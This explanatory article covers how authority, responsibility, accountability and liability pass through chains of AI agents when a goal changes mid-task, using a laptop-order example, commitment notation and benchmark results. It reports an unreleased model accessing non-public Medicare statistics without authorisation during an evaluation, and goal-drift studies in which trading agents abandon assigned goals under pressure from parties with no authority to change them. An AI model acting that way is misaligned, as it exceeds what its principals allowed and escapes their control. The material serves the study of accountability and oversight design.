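# Propagating responsibility through multi-agent systems when goals change mid-task

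## What it means to pass responsibility along a chain of agents

A multi-agent system is one in which several agents act in the same setting and affect one another's results. An agent is a software system, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. A language model by itself only produces text, but it becomes an agent when other software turns parts of that text into actions in a loop. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of such systems, describes this loop. The model names an operation, such as reading a file or transferring funds, and gives its parameters. An execution layer then carries out the operation. The result is added to the text the model reads before it proposes the next operation, so the sequence of actions is not fixed beforehand.

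An orchestrator is an agent that splits a large task and assigns the parts to sub-agents, which may split their parts again. The principal is the person or organisation that the work ultimately serves. In a hand-off, one agent passes all or part of a task to another. A delegation chain is the sequence of hand-offs from the principal to the agent that acts.

*SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, has a very short chain because its sub-agents cannot delegate further. The main agent writes a brief, and a sub-agent runs the searches in a separate context (a working text of its own) and returns a condensed report. The main agent cannot observe the steps in between, so it cannot tell a well-supported finding from an invented one unless the report cites its sources. In systems where sub-agents can delegate, the first agent often knows about the third only what the second reports.

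*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal without experiments, treats the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as part of delegation. Its authors worry most about long chains. As the distance grows between the person who wanted something done and the agent that does it, there may be nobody left who answers for the result, which they call an "accountability vacuum".

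The problem is older than language models. In the 1980 Contract Net Protocol, one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer picks a bidder. Later researchers modelled groups of agents on human organisations, with roles and duties, and asked what should happen when a member fails at its part. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Multi-Agent Organizations*, gave such organisations a formal notion of accountability, so that an account of what went wrong reaches an agent that can act on it. Given this work, the claim by Tomašev and his co-authors that multi-agent systems lack mechanisms for enforcing accountability seems too sweeping. However, Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, observe that the approach of Baldoni's group suits agents that are fairly alike and share a view of the task.

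Neither condition is safe to assume in the systems that spread in 2025 and 2026. Language models let agents hand over work in ordinary sentences, and shared protocols let agents from different makers work with one another. One such protocol, Google's A2A (Agent2Agent), lets an agent that has accepted a job pass part of it to another agent, which may pass it on again. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling obligations in commerce between agents, describes a buyer's agent that delegates sourcing to a broker agent, which delegates the booking to a carrier agent. If the booking fails, the chain itself does not show whether the fault lies with the agent that delegated the work, the one that re-routed it or the one that carried it out.

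### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

Writers on the subject often use these four words interchangeably. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, whose author counted 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. Computer scientists are not much stricter. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) explains one kind of responsibility as being held accountable for something that occurred, which gives two of the four words the same meaning. The words need separate meanings here because a single event can involve one of the four without the others.

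Authority is permission to take a given action for the principal. An agent can cause an outcome without authority. On 18 June 2026, during an evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, without authorisation. An agent can also have full permission to act and take no part in the harm that follows. Knowing who held which permissions is therefore not enough to determine who caused an outcome.

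Responsibility can be forward-looking, meaning a duty to bring something about, or backward-looking, meaning a share in having caused an outcome or failed to prevent it. A courier who has agreed to deliver a parcel tomorrow has only the forward-looking kind today. A person can also have backward-looking responsibility without having to explain anything to anyone. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which a passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers start talking and later marry. The passenger had a part in the marriage, but no one will call him to account for it.

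Accountability is the standing obligation to explain one's conduct to a particular party, who can act on the explanation. Cranefield and Oren divide it into three phases, following the literature on public administration. The accountable party supplies information, the two parties debate it, and the party receiving the account reaches a judgement, which may bring a sanction or some other remedy.

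In their fictional earthquake example, a supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route, meets an obstacle that isn't on any map, and arrives hours late. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allowed a survey only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator accepts this and lowers the limit to one hour for every robot. The robot had followed its rules throughout, but it was still accountable for the delay in the sense that it had to explain it, and its explanation was useful because it exposed a bad rule.

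Companies make a similar distinction in the RACI chart, a management tool named for the words responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Several people may be responsible for an activity because they work on it, but only the one person who can approve or reject it is accountable.

Liability is the legal obligation to bear the cost of a harm, and it can fall on a party that did nothing harmful itself. Suppose agent A hires agent B, B hires C, and C botches the work. Under the scheme Tomašev and colleagues propose, A claims its loss from B, even if every step B took was sound, because A's agreement is with B. B must then recover what it can from C.

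The Medicare case shows that people can be called to account before liability is settled. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, the company learnt of the access in August and notified the government on 10 September. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and conceded that the response had not been good enough. An executive therefore answered for what the model had done, but his apology does not decide whether anyone is legally liable for the breach.

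### A changed goal and a drifting agent

All four concepts presuppose a task, and tasks change while agents work on them. A goal change occurs when someone entitled to change the goal revises, withdraws or replaces it. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents that operate websites, gives an everyday example. A user asks for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston. After seeing the options, the user rules out overnight flights, then allows them if daytime flights cost more than $150 extra, and finally asks for nonstop flights only.

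Each message produces a new goal version, which is the goal as it stood between two changes. Numbering the versions lets us match any action to the goal in force at the time. Some messages add a requirement and keep the others, while some replace an earlier one. The message about the $150 is harder to handle because it replaces the earlier rule only if a condition holds, and the agent has to check the fares to find out whether it does. Two agents that have read that message could still disagree about what the user now wants if only one of them has seen the fares.

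Goal drift is a departure from the assigned goal without a decision by anyone entitled to change it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in charge of a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, then exposed them to news and stakeholder messages that pushed for lower emissions. The senders had no right to change the goal, so an agent that gave in was drifting. Most of the newer models kept to the original goal, but several drifted when they took over a run in which a weaker model had already done so. Agents in a delegation chain routinely take over unfinished work, and they can inherit an earlier agent's drift with it.

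Researchers also use "drift" for the opposite situation, in which someone entitled to change the goal has changed it and the agent keeps serving the old one. In another of their tests, Menon and colleagues rewrote the agent's standing instructions partway through, from maximising profit to minimising emissions, and they count it as drift when a model continues to pursue profit. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, use "intent drift" for the failure in which superseded parts of a request still shape an agent's answer or action. Here, both count as goal changes that the agent missed or ignored.

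The distinction between drift and a missed goal change matters when someone has to answer for the result. If an agent drifted, the inquiry starts with that agent and the pressures on it. If a goal change was missed, investigators trace the path the update should have taken, and they may find that nobody told the agent that finally did the wrong thing.

### The laptop order

Suppose that at 10:00 a manager asks a coordinator agent to buy 200 laptops for at most €150,000 (version 1 of the goal). The coordinator passes the job to a sourcing agent, which delegates payment to a payment agent. At 10:20 the manager changes the order to 120 laptops of another model (version 2). The coordinator tells the sourcing agent at 10:21, but the sourcing agent does not pass the change on. At 10:30 the payment agent pays a €30,000 non-refundable deposit for version 1 without checking which version is current.

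| Time | Event | Version in force | Coordinator has | Sourcing agent has | Payment agent has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Manager places the order; the hand-offs follow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10:20 | Manager changes the order | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10:21 | Coordinator tells the sourcing agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10:30 | Payment agent pays €30,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

No agent in this example drifted. The payment agent did what version 1 of the goal required, and under that version the payment was a success because it went towards the right laptops and used a fifth of the permitted sum. Under version 2, the same payment was a €30,000 loss on laptops the manager no longer wanted. A judgement that the payment was right or wrong is therefore incomplete unless it names the goal version.

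The loss could have been just as large without any agent being at fault. If the payment agent had paid at 10:15, the deposit would still have been lost when the manager changed the goal at 10:20, but every agent would have acted on the version then in force, and the €30,000 would have been the cost of the manager's change of mind. The payment at 10:30 is different because the payment agent acted on a version that had been out of date for ten minutes. For nine of those minutes, the sourcing agent had the information that the payment agent needed to act on the current version.

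The case raises three questions. The first is who had to pass the change on, which concerns forward-looking responsibility and has more than one defensible answer. The sourcing agent had delegated the payment, so it was the obvious agent to recall it. But Tomašev and colleagues want a change of specification to trigger corrective action across the entire chain. Where one central agent oversees the work, they make it responsible for cancelling and reassigning tasks. On that view, the coordinator still had work to do after 10:21. However, it could not have noticed that its message had gone no further if it saw as little of its sub-agents' work as the main agent in SearchSwarm does. The payment agent might also have had a duty to ask before spending money that could not be recovered.

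A system is auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct and judge its actions later. An auditor who read only the payment agent's log would see a deposit that matched its instructions and find no fault. The auditor also needs records of the change at 10:20 and the message at 10:21, and some sign that no further message followed. The absence of a message is hard to prove. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that a gap in a record can mean either that a step never took place or that the system failed to record it, and they treat telling the two apart as an open problem.

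Two principles from the research are in tension over who is accountable for the €30,000. Tomašev and colleagues hold that an agent is accountable for the whole of a task it has accepted and cannot excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor, which makes it hard for the coordinator to shift responsibility to the sourcing agent. Baldoni's group, as Cranefield and Oren report, starts from the rule that an agent can be accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted. The payment agent had accepted version 1 and never saw version 2. If both principles hold, the payment agent may be the least accountable, while the coordinator still owes the manager an explanation, even though it passed on the news within a minute.

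## What a hand-off must settle before work begins

Much of the argument over the €30,000 comes from questions that nobody settled at 10:00. Neither of the two hand-offs between the agents specified who had to pass on a change or who had to confirm a payment before it went out. Agents can agree on these duties in advance, as companies do in a contract.

Current agents often get even simpler parts of a hand-off wrong. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent could use only its own role's tools and had to delegate work that needed other tools. The best of the 12 models tested completed 62% of the 300 tasks. On multi-stage operational workflows, it completed 78% of the stages but only half of the workflows. Newer models may do better, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the percentages.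 Some agents never delegated work that belonged to a colleague. Others left out essential material, such as the text of an article they wanted a colleague to publish. One asked a tester to edit a file on a code branch that did not exist yet, and did not repeat the request after creating the branch.

Yu and colleagues derive five duties for a delegating agent from these failures. It must choose the right specialist, hand over at the right moment, make sure the preconditions hold, pass on the exact content and identifiers, and repair the hand-off if it fails. The list is sensible, but it doesn't cover what to do if the person who wanted the work changes their mind.

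### Setting up the contract

Tomašev and colleagues propose a procedure that starts by deciding whether to delegate at all. For a short, predictable task with little at stake, negotiating terms and checking results can take more time and computing power than the task is worth, so an agent should do such a task itself.

Under "contract-first decomposition", a proposal for larger tasks, an agent may hand over a task only if someone can check the result precisely. Otherwise, the agent splits the task further until someone can check each part. "Find good laptops for the office" fails this test because two sensible people could disagree about whether the agent had succeeded. "Obtain a written offer for 200 units of a named model for at most €150,000" passes because the coordinator can compare the offer with the brief.

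The delegating agent then collects estimates of cost, duration and likely success from candidates, and keeps the alternative plans in case circumstances change. Its final specification must state at least the roles, the resource limits, how often the chosen agent reports, and which certifications it needs. The two agents also agree on how much freedom the chosen agent will have. The payment agent needs very little because it carries out one narrow instruction, while the sourcing agent needs more because it has to split its task and find another agent to make the payment.

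The contract protects both sides. The delegating agent gets performance requirements, a way to verify that they are met, and penalties for a breach. The agent doing the work gets compensation if the task is cancelled, and it can renegotiate if something unforeseen happens outside its control. In the version of the laptop story where the deposit is paid at 10:15, a written cancellation clause could have made the manager responsible for the €30,000 before anyone spent it.

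A precise check can still test for the wrong thing. The deposit paid at 10:30 would pass any check written for version 1 of the goal. Contract-first decomposition catches bad work, but it doesn't catch good work done for an abandoned goal unless the check also verifies which goal version is current.

The procedure is also untested, so it is unclear how many failures it would prevent or how much it would slow a real chain. Existing protocols only partly support it. Tomašev and colleagues note that A2A has no structured way for agents to negotiate scope, cost and liability before committing. They consider the remaining option, negotiating in ordinary sentences, too brittle for reliable automation.

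### Writing duties as commitments

Researchers on multi-agent systems have a compact notation for what one agent owes another:

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

In a commitment, the debtor promises the creditor that if the antecedent holds, the consequent will hold too. In *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, Singh (2008) calls an obligation to bring something about a practical commitment, to distinguish it from taking a position in an argument. In *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, Chopra and Singh (2009) use the example of a bookseller, Bookie, who offers Alice a book for $12, which is written C(Bookie, Alice, $12, book).

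The laptop hand-offs at 10:00 create three commitments:

- C1 = C(coordinator, manager, budget approved, 200 laptops bought for at most €150,000)
- C2 = C(sourcing agent, coordinator, brief received, 200 laptops bought for at most €150,000)
- C3 = C(payment agent, sourcing agent, supplier requests a deposit, deposit paid)

The manager can demand an explanation from the coordinator but not from the payment agent, which has made no commitment to the manager.

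*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) defines six operations on commitments. The "context", meaning the group within which the parties made the commitment, can also perform some of these operations, and it acts as a court of appeal if the parties disagree. In the laptop order, the context would be the manager's company.

| Operation | Effect | Who performs it | Example |
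|---|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment comes into force | Usually the debtor | The payment agent agrees to pay the deposit |
| Discharge | The debtor fulfils the commitment | Debtor | The payment agent pays |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | Debtor | The payment agent refuses to pay |
| Release | The debtor no longer has to perform | Creditor or context | The sourcing agent calls off the payment |
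| Delegate | Another agent takes on the duty | Old debtor, new debtor or context, depending on the definition | A backup agent takes over the purchase |
| Assign | Another party receives the claim | Creditor or context | The manager transfers the order to the finance department |

Cancelling and releasing both end a commitment, but they have different consequences for blame. Under the rule in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013), a debtor who cancels before the antecedent holds simply ends the commitment, but one who cancels afterwards violates it. Once the supplier had asked for its deposit, the payment agent could refuse only by breaking its promise, but the sourcing agent could still release it from the commitment without a breach. The sourcing agent had good reason to do so from 10:21, because the manager's new order had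 replaced C1 but C3 stayed in force until somebody acted on it.

Messages can also cross. Suppose the supplier withdraws its offer while the €30,000 is on its way. The buyer thinks the payment has bound the supplier, and the supplier thinks there was no longer an offer to accept. Chopra and Singh see no fundamental reason to favour either side, so the parties must agree beforehand which message prevails. If the payment prevails, the supplier must deliver. If the withdrawal prevails, the buyer releases the supplier and needs a separate promise to get its money back. In an example from Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, a merchant promises to refund the customer within nine days if it fails to ship on time.

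### Three ways to move a duty

Suppose the sourcing agent becomes overloaded and a backup agent is to take over the purchase. In the basic form of delegation that Chopra and Singh describe, the sourcing agent instructs the backup, which then makes its own commitment to the coordinator. The sourcing agent's commitment remains in force, so the coordinator can turn to either agent, and the sourcing agent, as Singh puts it, "remains ultimately responsible".

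This resembles the rule of Tomašev and colleagues that an agent answers for its subcontractors, but their subcontractor has a contract only with the agent that hired it, as the payment agent does in C3. Under Chopra and Singh's form of delegation, the payment agent would have made its promise directly to the coordinator. As the creditor, the coordinator could then have released the payment agent from that promise at 10:21 without relying on the sourcing agent to pass the message on. The direct link requires one extra message when the hand-off is set up, and in this case it could have saved €30,000.

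A claim can also pass to a new creditor while the debtor stays the same. If the manager goes on leave and assigns the order to the finance department, the coordinator still has to get the laptops but now answers to finance. In the basic message pattern, the manager tells the coordinator, and the coordinator makes a new commitment to finance. The manager keeps the original claim until he or she releases the coordinator, so without a release the coordinator has two creditors who may want different laptops. The company also has to decide whether finance may change the order, because receiving the claim doesn't settle that.

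The remaining possibility is full replacement, in which the backup takes over and the sourcing agent drops out. Chopra and Singh call this delegation without responsibility, and build it by adding to the basic form a cancellation message from the old debtor to the creditor. This seems too easy on the old debtor, because the sourcing agent only has to inform the coordinator, not get its agreement. Under the rule of Meneguzzi and colleagues, cancelling also violates the commitment if the antecedent already holds. Contract law calls such a replacement novation and generally requires the creditor's consent. In the notation, the coordinator can consent by releasing the sourcing agent once the backup has made its own commitment.

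The backup should also have to agree. Chopra and Singh's pattern obliges a new debtor to make the commitment as soon as the instruction arrives. Singh's older definition lets the new debtor perform the delegation, which fits better with the Baldoni group's principle that agents are accountable only for goals they have accepted.

If a backup replaces the sourcing agent with consent, the backup is responsible for the purchase from then on, but the sourcing agent still answers for its earlier conduct. If the coordinator had replaced the sourcing agent at 10:25, that agent would no longer have had to buy any laptops, but it would still have had to explain why it withheld version 2 for four minutes.

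### Where to put a liability firebreak

A manager cannot realistically check the work of an agent several hand-offs away. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose writing a "liability firebreak" into the contract. At that point, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, which in effect insures the user against failures there, or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

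They want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo. The only such action in the laptop chain is the non-refundable deposit, and the firebreak could go in two places. One is the hand-off from the sourcing agent to the payment agent. If the sourcing agent had asked for renewed authority at that point, shortly after 10:00, the manager would have confirmed version 1. The payment agent would have relied on that confirmation at 10:30 and still lost the deposit.

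The firebreak is better placed immediately before the payment. At 10:30 the payment agent would ask the manager whether to pay €30,000 towards 200 laptops of the original model. The manager, who had changed the order ten minutes earlier, would refuse. The question should go straight to the manager. The sourcing agent also had version 2 by then, but it had failed to pass on the change, so the safeguard should not depend on it. Even there, the firebreak would not have prevented the loss if the deposit had gone out at 10:15, before the order changed.

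The wording of the request matters too. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", where a human has little real control and is there mainly to absorb the blame. Asking the manager only to approve a €30,000 payment would come close to creating one. The manager might approve it believing it was for the new laptops, and would then be answerable for a mistake that the lack of detail had made likely. A fair request includes the model, the quantity, the goal version and a warning that the payment is non-refundable.

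A more basic problem with accepting liability is that software agents have no assets. If the payment agent accepted liability and paid at 10:30, it would owe the manager €30,000 that it does not have. Even if the law could hold software liable, the manager could not recover the money from the agent.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a partial answer. An agent would place a financial stake with a neutral holder before starting work, and could lose it if the delegating agent successfully challenged the result. In their sample bid, the agent charges 5 USDC (digital tokens worth about a dollar each) and stakes 0.50. These figures are only illustrative, but a stake of a tenth of the fee would be far too small here, because a payment agent might charge a few euros for a transfer that can lose €30,000. A stake large enough to cover that loss would have to come from the agent's owner. An agent can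 therefore accept liability only if a named person or company has agreed to pay, and should otherwise have to stop.

If every agent stopped to ask before every step, delegation would no longer save the manager time. Too many requests also weaken the safeguard. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to develop alarm fatigue and approve requests without reading them, so they want routine work to run uninterrupted and human attention to be reserved for uncertain or serious cases. In the laptop order, the agents can easily repeat a search or redraft an order, so they need to stop only once, before the deposit.

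Even a single stop can be expensive. If the supplier's offer expires at 10:35 and the manager is in a meeting until 11:00, the company loses the offer. The hand-off should therefore state what happens if nobody answers. For a non-refundable payment, the sensible default is not to pay. Some users will prefer to risk paying without an answer, and agents that compete on speed and price have an incentive to let them. This is why Tomašev and colleagues want compulsory checks for certain kinds of task, including financial transactions.

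### The minimum contents of a hand-off

The roles, limits, reports and certifications that Tomašev and colleagues require are a good start, but they would not have saved the deposit. A hand-off that can survive a change of goal needs several more terms. For the hand-off to the payment agent, they might look like this:

| Term | Entry for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Parties | Payment agent as debtor, sourcing agent as creditor, and the company that stands behind each |
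| Task and goal version | Pay the supplier's deposit for 200 laptops, version 1 |
| Check on the result | Supplier, model and amount match the current goal version |
| Limits | Total spending of at most €150,000, and no further delegation |
| Certification | Proof that the agent is approved to make company payments |
| Reports | One before each payment and one after it |
| Cancellation and renegotiation | The sourcing agent may call off the payment until the money leaves; the manager bears costs already incurred under the current version; either agent may reopen the terms if the supplier changes its offer |
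| Transfer of the duty | Only with the consent of the sourcing agent and the new debtor |
| Firebreak | Ask the manager before any non-refundable payment, and do not pay without an answer |
| Who may change the goal | The manager |
| Who must be told | The coordinator tells the sourcing agent, which tells the payment agent within two minutes |

The duty to pass on a change can itself be a commitment:

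C4 = C(sourcing agent, coordinator, goal change received, payment agent told within two minutes)

With C4 in place, it would be clearer who had to tell the payment agent. C4's condition was met at 10:21, when the sourcing agent learnt of version 2. By 10:23 the sourcing agent would have been in breach, seven minutes before the deposit went out.

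## Recognising that the goal has changed

Under C4, the sourcing agent has two minutes to tell the payment agent about a goal change, but the deadline only helps if it recognises the change. An instruction like "Make it 120 of the other model" is easy to recognise as a change. A note that the supplier will soon discontinue the old model is harder to classify, because it doesn't change the order but may lead the manager to want to revise it.

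### Kinds of change and their signs

| Kind of change | Example in the laptop order | Who may decide it | Sign it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added requirement | The laptops also need a three-year warranty | Manager | A new requirement that contradicts no earlier one |
| Withdrawn requirement | The warranty no longer matters | Manager | A message that removes a requirement and puts nothing in its place |
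| Replaced value | 120 laptops instead of 200 | Manager | Two values for the same item, of which only the later one counts |
| Cancelled task | Buy no laptops at all | Manager | A message that leaves nothing to carry out |
| Changed circumstances | The supplier stops selling the model | Nobody decides the event, but the manager decides how to respond | No message from the manager, only a fact that no longer matches the agent's notes |
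| Drift | The sourcing agent starts to favour low-emission laptops at a higher price | Nobody entitled to do so | Actions that no goal version explains |

An agent has to check a message's sender as well as its content. In one test, Menon and colleagues gave trading agents standing instructions to maximise profit, immediately followed by a user message to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the standing instructions in all ten runs, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. An agent that obeys the most recent message will accept a goal change from its manager, but it may also accept one from a supplier.

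Changed circumstances are harder to notice because nobody announces them. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes a 40-task test for this problem. The experimenters alter a document before the agent reads it and later restore the original. The agent passes only if its final answer fits the restored text rather than the version it first read. Similarly, if a sourcing agent checked the supplier's stock at 10:05, its information may be out of date by 10:30.

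A reviewer also needs to know whether the agent ever had the current information. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) separates agents that never acquired an update from agents that had it in their working text and still acted on the old version. The payment agent never acquired version 2 of the laptop order. If the sourcing agent had paid the deposit itself at 10:30, it would have made the mistake with version 2 in its working text, and better message delivery would not have prevented it.

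### What IntentFlux measures

The most direct evidence on superseded requirements comes from IntentFlux, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues introduced in September 2026 in *When Users Change Their Minds*. It treats a task as a set of goals, G, that the user can edit in three ways:

- Add(g): G becomes G ∪ {g}
- Delete(g): G becomes G \ {g}
- Replace(g, h): G becomes (G \ {g}) ∪ {h}

The laptop order starts as {200 units, old model, at most €150,000}. At 10:20, the manager sends a message changing the quantity and model, so the order becomes {120 units, new model, at most €150,000}. The budget stays the same because the manager didn't mention it.

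Zhang and colleagues start from tasks that already have a grader, including programming problems, school mathematics, database queries and calls to software tools. They split each task into goals and write a conversation that reaches those goals indirectly. A simulated user gives some values and later replaces them, and also adds "decoys", plausible requirements that the user later withdraws. A decoy stays in the benchmark only if obeying it would change the grade, because otherwise an agent could ignore the withdrawal and still pass. After the last edit, the user asks for the answer without repeating the final task.

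The main test has 125 tasks. At the light, medium and heavy levels of revision, a conversation contains up to one, three or five superseded values per goal, and up to the same number of decoys overall. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved completely.

| Model | Final task stated directly | Light revision | Medium revision | Heavy revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
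| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 74 fully correct tasks to 23. Ambiguous conversations probably explain little of this drop, since an audit found that the intended final goal was recoverable in 95% of the test tasks. The scores in the left-hand column look low partly because 42 of the tasks ask for summaries or descriptions of tables, which very rarely get full marks.

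Long conversations might confuse a model even if nothing in them changed. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the full task in the first message, then added messages confirming that nothing had changed until the conversation had as many turns as the one with revisions. The model's average score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 0.778 when it got the task in a single message, 0.734 in the long conversation without revisions, and 0.469 in the conversation with revisions.

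Length alone therefore explains little of the overall loss. Mathematics was an exception, since the model scored 0.667 there in both long conversations and 0.952 in a single message. Some of the gap between the control and the revised conversations may come from having to piece the task together, because the control states the whole task at the start, while the revised conversations spread it over many messages.

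Other experiments suggest that a single, clear edit is much less harmful. DynaRev, from a different group (Zhang and colleagues), compared giving all the requirements for 30 web tasks at once with adding them one by one. Across the five models, adding them one by one improved the results in 32% of cases, worsened them in 28% and made no difference in the rest. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) varied the type of change on school mathematics problems. GPT-5.5's score fell only from 99% to 97% after two revised values, but to 87.5% when the user twice moved on to a related task. Two additions, two revisions and two switches together reduced it to 80.5%. The manager's message at 10:20 contains two plain replacements, so an agent that reads it should usually cope, though repeated changes over a morning would be riskier.

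An agent can drop an old requirement and still mishandle its replacement. When Zhang and colleagues inspected IntentFlux conversations, they found that models often correctly left withdrawn goals out of their answers, but a common mistake in tool calls was to put a new value in the wrong field. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes tying a goal to the wrong object from losing the goal. An order for 120 laptops of the old model would be a wrong-object failure, and a reviewer who checked only the quantity would miss it.

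### Why old conclusions survive

StateForge, which Zhang and colleagues built alongside IntentFlux, keeps a list of the requirements still in force. After each message from the user, a language model updates the list and removes conclusions that depended on a deleted or replaced requirement. StateForge inserts the list just before the user's latest message, which keeps it near the end of the text that the agent reads. It also checks the format of the finished answer.

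This raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score from 0.367 to 0.467. The 0.367 comes from a separate comparison, so it isn't comparable with the 0.469 in the length test. Two tools that only compress the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392. A shorter history can still contain both "200 laptops" and "120 laptops", and the agent has to work out which one applies.

StateForge may not need its elaborate list, however. In a later run with the same computing budget, a plain recap of the conversation scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference well within the margin of error. The safer conclusion is that restating the current requirements helps, in whatever form.

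Much of the loss remained even with a perfect list. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model the true final goal just before it answered, it scored 0.549, which was 0.229 below its score when it received the task in a single message. Tack and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap on database queries where the user had switched tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 65% on these queries, 75% with an exact reminder of the current request at every turn, and 80% when it got the request in one message.

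Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that conclusions drawn from an old goal can remain in use after the goal changes. Suppose the sourcing agent divides €150,000 by 200 at 10:05 and notes a ceiling of €750 per laptop. At 10:21 it correctly replaces 200 with 120. If the budget still stands, the ceiling should now be €1,250. But a search for outdated requirements would miss "€750 per laptop" because it doesn't mention the old quantity, and the agent might reject every suitable offer. The agent may also have chosen its supplier because that supplier stocked the old model.

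The experiment with the true final goal fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The model could still see the whole conversation, including the old requirements, which may have distracted it directly. Trading agents provide more concrete evidence. When Menon and colleagues had agents move from an interim goal of low emissions to their main goal of profit, several put new money into profitable shares but kept the environmental shares they had already bought. Their instructions covered the entire budget, so they should have sold the old shares too. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), agents fail to correct what the old goal left behind more often than they take a new action against the goal.

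### Changes that arrive while the agent is acting

In the main IntentFlux test, the agent answers after the conversation has ended, but in the laptop order, the change arrives when the agents have already done part of the work. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, which tests this situation with 165 tasks on simulated websites, such as a shop, a map and a discussion forum. By default, the user interrupts 60% of the way through the run that the agent would have made on the original request, and adds, corrects or withdraws a detail.

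When the user added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 about 23%. Most of the successes came within the first ten actions. These models date from 2025, so the comparison between types of change is more useful than the percentages. Agents almost always failed when they never received a user's correction, but they did noticeably better when they were never told that the user had withdrawn a detail. An agent can therefore miss a withdrawal and still produce a good result. IntentFlux avoids this problem by keeping only decoys that affect the grade.

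In InterruptBench, Zou and colleagues compare agents that received the update with agents that didn't. They don't include agents that knew everything from the start, so the benchmark doesn't show how much harm an interruption does. Success generally rose as they sent more updates, but each update contained information the agent needed.

In their case study, a user wants to compare walking and driving times to a university, then specifies the starting point after the agent has already requested a route. In the failed run, the "From" field on the map still contains the old starting point, so the agent reports times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, the agent edits the field and recalculates the route before answering. An acknowledgement of the change is weak evidence that the agent has acted on it, so a reviewer should check the state of the form, the order or the bank transfer,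 which is much better evidence.

DynaRev supports the same conclusion with models from the autumn of 2026. The five models' immediate reactions were suitable for between 67% and 69% of revisions. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 68% of the revised requirements when it had reacted suitably, and 63% when it had not. In one failed run, an agent correctly worked out that a condition had made a cheaper option acceptable, but then chose the more expensive one.

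An agent can reach the new goal without having changed course in time. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026) reports a test in which a robot was moving a package of alphabet soup when the instruction changed to cream cheese. The robot had achieved the new goal in 4 of 15 runs after 300 actions, and in all 15 after 600, but in every run it finished moving the soup first. A purchasing agent that behaved like this would pay the €30,000 deposit on the old laptops and then buy 120 new ones. It would pass a final check against version 2 despite having lost the deposit.

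None of these benchmarks includes a task that is cancelled outright, so they measure how well agents switch to a different goal but not how reliably they stop when there is nothing left to do.

### When nobody changed the goal

Drift leaves no message, so a reviewer has to judge whether it has occurred by comparing the agent's actions with the goal. If the original supplier runs out of stock, an agent that changes supplier is adapting, while one that changes the model has changed the order. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that evaluators still have no agreed criterion for separating acceptable adaptation from drift. A precise goal version makes the two easier to tell apart. Version 1 specifies the model but not the supplier, so the sourcing agent may choose another supplier without asking.

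*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced the trading experiments. Every agent tested drifted to some extent under pressure, and agents drifted more the longer they had spent on an interim goal. Explicit instructions to ignore competing aims reduced the drift. Among the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested, inherited drift was most widespread when the models took over a long run in which GPT-4o-mini had pursued an interim goal and then drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten steps. Most models recovered in a simulated emergency department, where the agent only had to put patients in order, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

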